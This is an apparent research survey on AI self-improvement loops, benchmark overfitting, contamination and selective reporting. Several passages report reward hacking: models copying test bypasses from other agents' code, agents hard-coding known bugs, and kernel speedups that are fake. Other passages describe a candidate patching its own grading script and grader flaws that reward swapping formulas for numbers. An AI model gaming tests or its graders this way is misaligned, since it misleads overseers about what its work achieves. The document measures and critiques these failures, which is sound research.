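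Rogero describes a quirk that passed through several OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained a reward model to favour a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained against it mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models, which acquired the same tendency. This is proxy drift across generations of a commercial product, but it affected the models' style and not research results.

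Hacks can also spread through shared code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they learned to bypass a weak test program, then showed the small models' code to other models as examples for different tasks. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained a known bypass, passed the weak test and failed a strict one. After seeing ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9 percent of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent.

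The team also built chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing code. Honest solutions usually diluted the hacks, but on hard tasks some hacks persisted or spread after the original source had left. A simplified version of the team's model explains the difference. Suppose each agent sees $k$ passing programs, and a small fraction $x$ of them are hacks. Let $\theta$ be the chance that one hacked example leads the agent to submit a hack, and $u$ the chance that it solves a task honestly. The agent sees a hack with probability of about $kx$, so the fraction of hacks among the next agent's examples is roughly

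$$x' \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x.$$

With five examples and a 4 percent chance of copying, the fraction falls by more than half at each step if agents solve 50 percent of tasks honestly, but doubles if they solve only 10 percent. Difficult research problems could resemble the second case. However, the researchers deliberately trained the first cheating agent in each chain, and the later agents' weights never changed, so the experiment does not show a hack entering a successor model.

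There is much less evidence that an agent's false experimental result has changed the design of a successor. Rogero's survey, which collects the most striking incidents of 2026, includes no such case. People still do much of the checking, and Anthropic judges Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers. Engineers also tend to discover a fake speedup when they use it in a full training run. A method that falsely raises a benchmark score by a few points is harder to catch, and a laboratory that adopted one might never find out.

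METR argued in 2025 that such cheating could hold back the automation of alignment research more than that of capabilities research. Engineers can check capabilities work against firm measures such as running time and prediction error, while alignment research has fewer such measures.

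## Whether gains carry over to unseen tasks and later rounds

Several teams have tested improved agents on tasks that played no part in selection, and many of the agents did better on those tasks too. They would not have if proxy drift explained most of the progress that loops report. The best evidence comes from Weco AI, whose researchers also ran the kernel and SpecBench experiments.

### Eight days of AIDE²

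Srikanth and colleagues built AIDE² from two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a public score to raise, such as the accuracy of a model that the code trains. It edits the code until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then submits one solution. The researchers score that solution on private data, and the agent's grade is its average private score over all tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the current version. The rewrite replaces the current version only if its grade is higher.

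The selection tasks covered training models, solving contest-style optimization problems and improving the harnesses of other agents. Every version had the same budget. In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites of a deliberately simple starting agent and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites.

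The inner agents never saw the private scores, but the outer loop used them to select candidates and showed them to its proposer, so the rise in the grade probably includes some luck. Part of the rise may also come from a patch in the final version of the agent. The private scoring script for one task abandoned all its test cases whenever one failed, and the patch prevented this. This fixed a real fault, but it could raise the grade without making the agent a better researcher. It also means a candidate was able to change how its own work was graded.

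The outside benchmarks avoid both problems because the loop never used them. Srikanth's team tested the starting agent, the incumbents from steps 47 and 85, and Weco's production agent on these benchmarks. ALE-Bench has programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench has data-science competitions, and FML-Bench has research codebases to improve. In a task based on WeatherBench 2, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model, which is unlike anything in the selection tasks. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

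| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Version 85 beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, by margins too large to be luck on at least the first three. The weather result is less certain because it comes from one task with three attempts per agent. Most of the improvement came by step 47. The gate later accepted two more rewrites, each with a higher grade, but only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose. The other three scores changed by less than their margins of error. The later gains in the grade may have been partly luck, or a better harness may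 have had little left to improve on those three benchmarks.

Some of the gain came from fixing an obvious weakness. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, and five of its FML-Bench runs ended early because the prompt became too long for the model to read. Version 85 used short summaries instead, which made its prompts up to 50 times smaller. Such a change helps on almost any long task, which may be why it carried over so well.

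The new harness also worked with models that the loop had not used. On ALE-Bench, with a larger budget, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with version 85, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting agent. On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness raised Fable 5's score by no more than the margin of error.

### Less hacking on unseen kernels

Srikanth's team also ran the agents on the kernel test, whose tasks had not been used for selection. They counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 1.02 times as fast as the standard version when run by itself, but crashed or lost over half of that speedup when used to train a whole network. The hacking rate was 55 percent for the starting agent, 39 percent for version 47, 32 percent for version 85 and 39 percent for the production agent.

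The loop never measured hacking, so the fall is evidence against the idea that selecting on a score must produce agents that exploit scores, but the evidence is weak. The test had 38 combinations of kernel and network, so the rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 hacks. The drop from 21 to 12 is about twice its standard error if the combinations are independent, and they probably are not, because the same kernel can appear in more than one network. All three agents come from a single line of descent, and another run might have shown a rise. An agent's rate would also fall if it produced fewer kernels that looked fast.

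Nobody has identified which rewrite lowered the rate. One candidate is an instruction in version 85 telling the model that its solutions will be tested on private data it cannot see and that it should prefer methods that generalize. The gate may have favoured such an instruction because the grade depended on private data. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the gate rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score. A gate that used the public score would have accepted them.

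### Moving an agent to another benchmark

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the other main evidence of transfer. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from their SWE-bench run on Polyglot, where it solved 28.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. An agent selected on Polyglot solved 30.7 percent, so selection on SWE-bench produced about nine tenths of the improvement that selection on Polyglot did.

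The reverse transfer, from Polyglot to SWE-bench, was much smaller. The best Polyglot agent solved 24.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent and 50.0 percent for the agent selected on SWE-bench. This may be because SWE-bench problems often require changes to several files in a large project, while most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file from scratch. Tools for finding and editing lines in large files help with both kinds of work, but methods suited to writing a single file may not help in a large project.

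The agent evolved on SWE-bench also outperformed the starting agent when both used other language models. With o3-mini, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 19.0 to 59.5 percent, a larger gain than in the original run. When the researchers ran the loop only on Polyglot's Python tasks, the resulting agent did about as well in other languages as one selected on tasks in all the languages.

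The starting agent was very basic here too, and the loop gave it tools for reading specific lines and replacing specific strings instead of whole files. Those tools are useful for programming in general, so it is not surprising that they helped elsewhere. An agent that already has them may have fewer general improvements left to find.

Transfer to new tasks of the same kind is easier, and a loop can achieve it with few examples. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, Borthwick (2026) evolved agents for two public leaderboards run by the Allen Institute for AI, which did the scoring. For data-science coding, the loop used 100 training examples, and the best agent scored 0.873 on 900 other problems, ahead of the best rival score of 0.849. For finding scientific papers, it used 66 training examples, and the best agent scored 0.501 on 267 other problems, ahead of the best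 rival score of 0.433. Each round drew a random batch of 14 or 20 examples, and the loop ranked agents by their wins and losses over many batches, which probably reduced the effect of any one lucky score.

### Three optimizers and ten new tasks

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent can keep improving as new tasks arrive. They started with 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and gave three optimizers 200 attempts each to improve the same agent. They then added 10 new tasks, tested the tuned agents without further changes, and gave each optimizer another 200 attempts on all 22 tasks. GEPA edits only the prompt, Meta-Harness edits code, and RELAI-VCL edits both and rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve.

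The table gives pass rates in percent, with two attempts per task. The rates for the new tasks alone can be calculated from the other two first-round columns.

| Agent | First 12 tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22 tasks | All 22 after second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 62.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 35.0 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6 | 70.0 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 65.0 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

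Meta-Harness gained the least on the first tasks but did best on the new ones. In 20 attempts at the new tasks, GEPA's agent had only three fewer successes than the starting agent, and Meta-Harness's had four more. Meta-Harness's one accepted change made the agent better at detecting when a command had finished and at handling badly formed tool calls, which helps with any command-line task.

Wang and colleagues conclude that gains built on each other only with RELAI-VCL, and they credit its rule against breaking solved tasks. The final column cannot fully support this conclusion, because all 22 tasks had become selection tasks by then. A third batch of new tasks would have been a better test. RELAI-VCL's rise from 72.7 to 77.3 percent in the second round is only two more successes in 44 attempts. The rule could plausibly filter out narrow tricks, since they are more likely to break something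 else. But RELAI-VCL could also edit more parts of the agent than its rivals, and all the researchers work for the company that makes it.

Meta-Harness's drop from 68.2 to 59.1 percent looks avoidable. Every candidate from its second round did worse than the incumbent, so a gate that compared them reliably would have kept the incumbent.

### A loop that gained nothing on held-out tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, got a more negative result on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They split its 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the final harness and 34 for the test, then ran an existing method for rewriting harnesses with three models. The pass rate on the test tasks rose from 63.3 to 64.5 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1 percent with GPT-5.4 and fell from 54.4 to 53.0 percent with GPT-5.4 mini. The average across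 the three models was 63.2 percent before and after.

The paper describes this as a strong tendency to overfit, but the average pass rate rose only from 67.6 to 69.7 percent even when the researchers searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. Their loop was limited to five rounds, while the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 iterations and AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites. The researchers also suggest that a simple harness may already be enough for most of the tasks these models can solve. The experiment with 34 test tasks and two runs could also have missed a real gain of a few points.

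One of their experiments did show a clear decline. They ran the loop without test results, so the agent had to judge its own work, and they always kept the latest harness. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 75.3 to 69.7 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini each gained between one and two percentage points.

They also compared the loop with a simpler use of the same computing budget. Without test results, the agent attempted each task five times with the original harness and chose the answer it judged best. This raised the average pass rate from 68.2 to 72.3 percent, while rewriting the harness lowered it to 67.4. Even a real gain from a loop may therefore take more computing than the same gain from repeated attempts. The comparison depends on how long the harness stays in use, because the search runs only once, while repeated attempts require extra computing on every new task.

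Rewriting the harness worked much better in unfamiliar computer games, where the agent adapted its tools and memory to each game as it played. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, agents that rewrote their harness scored an average of 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, while agents with a fixed harness scored 43.3 and 21.1. The goal was only to do well at the game being played, so fitting the harness to that game would be a failure only if someone wanted to use it on other tasks.

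### A high score does not make a good parent

Self-improvement loops that rewrite the agent depend on a second proxy. They use an agent's score on ordinary tasks to decide which agent should produce the next version, which assumes that the score also measures the ability to improve oneself. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper states this assumption openly.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing agents with their descendants. They use the biological term "clade" for an agent and all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity is the score that the best agent in its clade is expected to reach by the end of the search. They prove that a system that knew this value exactly could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, each self-modification uses one unit of budget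 and proofs use none.

No real system knows the value, so they estimate it by pooling test results. If $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ found so far, the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{tasks passed by all agents in } C(a)}{\text{tasks attempted by all agents in } C(a)}.$$

Suppose agent A passes 27 of 60 tasks and its descendants pass 45 of 150, while agent B passes 20 of 60 and its descendants pass 90 of 150. A's own score is higher, at 45 percent to B's 33, but pooling each agent's results with its descendants' gives 34 percent for A and 52 percent for B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B as the next parent, although agents with few results still have some chance of being chosen.

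After each search, Wang and colleagues calculated how well the measure that guided it had predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. For the clade measure, they left out the agent's own results and the branch containing the best descendant, so that the prediction would not include the result it was meant to predict. They compared the clade measure with the agents' own scores in the Darwin Gödel Machine and in SICA, a similar self-improving coding agent. The table gives the correlations weighted by the number of test results behind each prediction, with unweighted correlations in brackets.

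| Guiding measure | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.27 (0.27) |
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 (0.41) | 0.38 (0.36) |
| Clade measure, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 (0.51) | 0.63 (0.87) |

An agent's own score therefore accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best scores. Noise probably explains part of this weak relationship. An agent that solves 45 percent of tasks has a standard error of about 6.4 points on a 60-task test. If agents' true abilities have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, the correlation between their scores and their descendants' success would be only 0.71, even if true ability predicted that success perfectly. The clade measure is less affected by noise because it pools more results.

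A clade's performance is also an imperfect measure of skill at self-improvement. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so a clade can do well because its members are good at programming, even if none are good at rewriting agents. An agent with many descendants also has more chances to have one that scores high. The clade measure may still be the better guide for a search.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's searches finished slightly ahead. Starting from 40 percent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, its best agent reached 56.7 percent, two tasks ahead of the Darwin Gödel Machine at 53.3 percent, while SICA reached 50.0 percent. A longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the resulting agent solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for its starting version, so about two thirds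 of the gain carried over.

The agent with the highest test score may not be the best parent. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) took four pools of four agents and had every agent produce three modified versions. In every pool, the offspring that improved the most came from an agent other than the top scorer. If scores were unrelated to improvement, this would still happen in all four pools about 32 percent of the time. High scorers also have less room to improve, and a parent with a lucky score makes its offspring look worse by comparison.

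*Organon* (2026) reports that crediting each parent with its best child's score misled the search. The system kept preferring a program with a speedup of 1.13 over one with a speedup of 2.85. The weight of this credit was then cut to 5 percent. The best child's score is a much noisier guide than the pooled results of a whole clade.

### Letting the improved agent run the loop

A more direct test is to have an improved agent propose the next changes. In AIDE²'s main run, Weco's production agent instead wrote all 99 rewrites, and the accepted versions were only the material it worked on. The run therefore could not show whether a bad change makes later changes worse or a good one speeds them up.

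In a separate "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues used version 47 as the proposer in three runs and the production agent in three others. All six runs started with version 47 as the incumbent. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 with version 47 as the proposer and 0.782 with the production agent. Version 47's runs got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, and the other runs after about 40, but the results varied so much that the researchers call the test inconclusive. They saw no obvious sign that self-improvement had made version 47 a worse proposer. The test did not include the original agent, so it cannot show whether the accepted rewrites had made its descendants better proposers.

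*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a loop can improve the part of a program that makes the improvements. Each program in the study contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The researchers ran the loop on predicting whether conferences would accept papers and on designing rewards for training robots. They then moved the resulting programs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

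To measure the meta agent's skill, the researchers froze it and gave it 50 attempts to write a better task agent. They chose the attempt that did best on validation problems and measured its accuracy gain on separate test problems. Over five runs, the original meta agent had a median gain of zero, while the evolved programs had a median gain of 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. It had learned, among other things, to record results and keep notes on what had worked.

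A gain of 0.630 exaggerates the difference in skill. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and a meta agent could gain a great deal just by fixing that. When the researchers let the whole program keep changing for 200 rounds, the evolved programs reached 0.640 and the original program reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved meta agent seems to have sped up the early search without clearly raising the final score. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the main experiments also kept the tasks, the grader and the rule for choosing parents fixed, which limits how much of the loop was improving itself.

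There is only weak evidence that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got better at improving themselves. In the original paper, the full system scored higher than a version in which the original agent wrote every change. Chen and colleagues note that this comparison tests whether it helps to let the agent that writes the changes evolve, but doesn't test early and late versions of that agent from the same starting point. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalysed the runs and found that a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average edit raised the score by 1.1 points, no more than its standard error.

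The reanalysis then simulated searches whose edits were as likely to do harm as good. Selection alone raised the median best score to 0.51, close to the 0.50 that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached. The version with a fixed proposer reached 0.39, and its simulated runs had a median of 0.44. The simulated ranges overlap so much that either score could have come from either system. The evolved agents could still be better programmers, as the transfer tests suggest, because selection can accumulate real gains from undirected changes. But the rising score does not show that they became better at choosing what to change.

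### What separates the loops that transferred

The successful loops mostly selected on varied or realistic tasks, where it is hard to raise the score with a trick. AIDE² used three kinds of research task, and SWE-bench takes real problems from many projects. But when another team ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on 30 security tasks, several agents hard-coded the bugs they had seen. Variety cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL did well on new tasks after tuning on only 12.

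Whether gains carry over also seems to depend on the kind of change the loop makes. Better file editing, shorter prompts and more reliable tool calls helped on new tasks, while lists of lessons about old tasks did not. Restricting the loop to code changes would not be enough to prevent overfitting to old tasks, because an agent can store assumptions about particular tasks in code as easily as in a prompt.

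Reducing noise in the gate can also help. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a search that scored each candidate once sometimes accepted one that had scored well by luck, then stalled within four rounds. Averaging 16 attempts per candidate raised the mean final test score from 61.4 to 64.4 percent, and the best run's score from 64.8 to 72.7 percent. This supports Hu and Tang's account of lock-in, though each comparison took 16 times as much compute.

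None of these studies varied the features one at a time, and several tend to occur together. The clearest gains came from long searches that began with crude agents, and the flat result came from a short search on tasks the starting agents already passed most of the time. A better starting point may leave only improvements that are specific to the test, or it may just require a longer search. In one small example from *Hyperagents*, a loop that started from an existing expert-built grader raised accuracy on the full mathematics benchmark only from 0.561 to 0.601.

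Weco and RELAI also had a stake in their results because they were testing their own systems, whereas the critical study came from a group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that was testing someone else's method. Most of the successful searches lasted 100 rounds or fewer and left the language model's weights unchanged, so they provide little evidence about what happens over thousands of rounds or when a loop retrains the model.

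## Benchmark progress across the machine learning field

The machine learning field has run something like a self-improvement loop for decades. Research groups propose methods and score them on a shared benchmark, and other groups adopt the winners and try to beat them. For almost ten years, for example, image recognition researchers tuned and compared their models on the same ImageNet photographs, which the models had to sort into 1,000 categories.

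The field's record is good evidence about the effects of reusing tests, because researchers kept scoring new proposals on old test sets and building on whatever did well. The comparison with a self-improvement loop is weaker in other respects. No single gate decided what to keep, so several lines of work could survive at once. People also noticed absurd results and replaced benchmarks they no longer trusted. The record is poor evidence about loops that damage their own proposer, because for most of this history the proposers were human and adopting a bad model did not make the next proposal worse.

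A benchmark can mislead the field in at least four ways, and each calls for a different check.

| Problem | Cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set overfitting | Researchers keep whatever suits one particular set of test items | New items from the same source |
| Contamination | Training data include test questions or answers | Items written after training, or attempts to make the model recite old ones |
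| Selective reporting | Developers publish only their best result | All the results, or a fresh score for the published one |
| Narrow construct | The test covers only part of the ability people care about | A different kind of test |

### How much harm reuse could have done

Statisticians had good reason to expect severe overfitting. Suppose a contestant faces a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and knows nothing about the subject. She submits 1,000 sets of random answers and sees the score of each. The best set will score about 51.6 percent. She can do much better by reversing every set that scored below 50 percent and then answering each question by majority vote. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the vote scores about

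$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is again the chance that a standard normal draw is below $z$. Here that is 60 percent, although she would still get only 50 percent on new questions.

The trick works because her last submission depends on the earlier scores. If researchers choose all $k$ models before seeing any score, the largest error grows only with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, it is at most about 2.3 points with 95 percent confidence. If later models can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, with $\sqrt{k/n}$.

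In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" to limit this damage. The researcher can access the held-out data only through a program. When the researcher asks for a model's score, the program compares the model's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the researcher needs new data.

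Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler rule for public competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). The leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 1 point, nearly all of the contestant's random submissions would return the same score, so she could not tell which ones to reverse. The protection is incomplete, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the information the Ladder reveals each time it releases a new best score.

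### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

ImageNet and most other benchmarks had no such protection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten categories. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave paid workers nearly the same labelling instructions.

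Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows five ImageNet methods, from an approach that predates modern neural networks to one of the best models of 2018.

| Method | Original images (%) | New images (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
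| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older models did. They should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted models to the original ImageNet images. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original images and by 28.2 on the new ones, so although the original scores were inflated by more than 10 points, they did not overstate the gain. The ranking also barely changed. PNASNet fell from first on the original images to third on the new ones, within a fraction of a point of the leader.

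Recht's team thinks the new images were harder. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the given category. They then built three versions of the new test with different average levels of agreement. Compared with the original test, accuracy was 11.8 points lower at 73 percent agreement, 3.2 points lower at 85 percent, and 2.1 points higher at 93 percent. How people choose the images can therefore affect accuracy more than the choice among most of the models.

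This explanation is incomplete, because average agreement on the original images was 71 percent, so by this measure the 73 percent version should have been about as easy. Recht and colleagues call harder images their leading hypothesis, but they cannot exclude a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same number of points. Neither possibility changes the finding that the later models really were better.

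### Kaggle's private scores

Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison because it randomly splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout a competition, and their private scores decide the winner at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

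The closest analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In 33 of them, public and private scores rose together almost point for point. The organizers of the other confirmed that the two parts of its test were not comparable. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gap between public and private scores was typically below 1 point. Top submissions had larger gaps in two competitions, one with a public test of only 90 examples and the other with brain recordings from only seven people.

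In a speech recognition competition, contestants made 24,263 submissions against a public test of 3,171 examples. With so many submissions per example, worst-case theory puts no useful limit on how wrong the public scores could be. Yet the best submissions did slightly better on the private test than on the public one. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the public scores of the best submissions were about 1 point too high.

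Test-set reuse had a measurable effect, as gaps between public and private scores were often larger than chance would produce, especially among top submissions. But with more than 100,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, also reports that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

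The public test of 90 examples is closer in size to the selection sets of many automated loops than to the tests in most of these competitions. Hu and Tang, for example, saw large inflation on selection sets of 16 questions.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. A group that tries an idea and sees no clear improvement on the best published score usually drops it, so most failed attempts have little influence on later work. Recht and colleagues add that researchers test only a narrow range of models, not random guesses. Networks trained in similar ways on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves less room for luck when choosing among them. The ImageNet results could not show which explanation matters more.

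Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related idea, that successful methods are short to describe. A description of $b$ bits can pick out at most $2^b$ different models. With 95 percent confidence, the test scores of all of them lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}}$$

of their true accuracy, however long the search that found them. For a 100-bit description and a test of 50,000 examples, that is 2.7 points.

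In one set of experiments, an AI agent searched for good models using a validation set. A fresh agent then received the training data and an extremely short prompt, and tried to match the result. In a second experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. The results support the idea that good methods can be described briefly. When the researchers deliberately made the search overfit, short prompts no longer reproduced its results, because a model that has memorized quirks of the validation set needs a longer description.

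A short description doesn't protect against a flaw in the grader, since one line may be enough to exploit it. *The Resolution Hypothesis* includes an audit of published gains from loops that optimize agents. One evaluation for the SpreadsheetBench benchmark read cells without recalculating them, so every formula counted as empty, and an agent could raise its score by replacing correct formulas with plain numbers. The grader for a set of competition mathematics problems accepted only a bare integer, so an agent could gain points by changing how it formatted its answers.

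### Answers in the training data

Language models are trained on text collected from across the internet, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. A model's score can therefore be inflated even the first time anyone tests it.

The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024 after software engineers screened 1,699 problems from open-source Python projects and kept 500. It became the standard measure of coding agents, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, and each reproduced details of the original fix for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact code change for a task when told only its ID number.

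GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

Some of the benchmark's tests had the opposite fault and rejected correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that relied only on the task descriptions would struggle to score above 84 percent, and the best published score had already reached 80.9 percent. Near that ceiling, a higher score is likely to reflect memory or lucky guesses about unstated requirements. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but did not estimate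 how many points this adds.

Contamination matters less when comparing two harnesses around the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not retrain its language model, so any SWE-bench fixes the model had memorized were available to both the first and last agents. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench is therefore more trustworthy than the final score of 50 percent, though part of the gain could still come from the later harness making the model better at recalling old fixes.

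OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Human reviewers judged 249 of those tasks to be broken, and a review led by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, classified 15 to 24 percent of the tasks as unsolvable.

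Based on the number of tasks human reviewers judged broken, a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed at least 105 of them. Some had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass, but reviewers named this as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. If the reviewers were right, the model must have passed at least some of the others by guessing well or already knowing the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Cursor's audit found similar copying.

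### Publishing the best of many tries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the rating of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.

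In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of its comparisons. If the versions differ in quality, some of that rise could reflect the release of a better model. But the researchers also ran private tests on the live site and found that even identical or nearly identical models can gain an advantage this way, because the company publishes the score that benefited most from luck.

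The paper also found that the site showed closed commercial models more often than open ones, which gave their developers more data about how visitors vote. It argues that this led to overfitting to the Arena. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user. If so, they measure something narrow, and publishing every result would not change that.

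The same selection can occur in research on self-improving agents, because many studies report one run of a loop. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested several methods that let web agents build a memory from past tasks. Over three runs, these agents' results varied more than the plain agent's in 17 of 24 comparisons, and in 11 of them the variation was more than 50% greater. An early success or failure changes what the agent remembers, which changes how it handles later tasks. A single good run is therefore weaker evidence about a self-improving agent than about an ordinary one.

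To measure how often studies deal with this problem, Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of recursive self-improvement. Only 22 percent ran the full loop at least twice and tested the results independently. In the random sample that people coded, the figure was 14 percent. Twenty-six studies made the most ambitious claim, that their loop had become better at making improvements, but only 4 of them compared an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure from the same starting point and on the same budget.

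These figures show that evidence is missing, not that the results are false. But two of the experiments that Chen's team cite found the gap between scores and actual performance that such checks are meant to catch. In one, a model graded its own answers and accepted more and more of them, but its accuracy on a hidden test did not change. In the other, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were meant for.

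### Code that passes tests but not review

A score can be honestly obtained, repeatable and free of contamination, and still measure too little. Epoch AI, a research organization, points out that SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects. The benchmark also accepts any change that passes the tests, whereas project maintainers care whether the code is readable and whether it breaks anything else.

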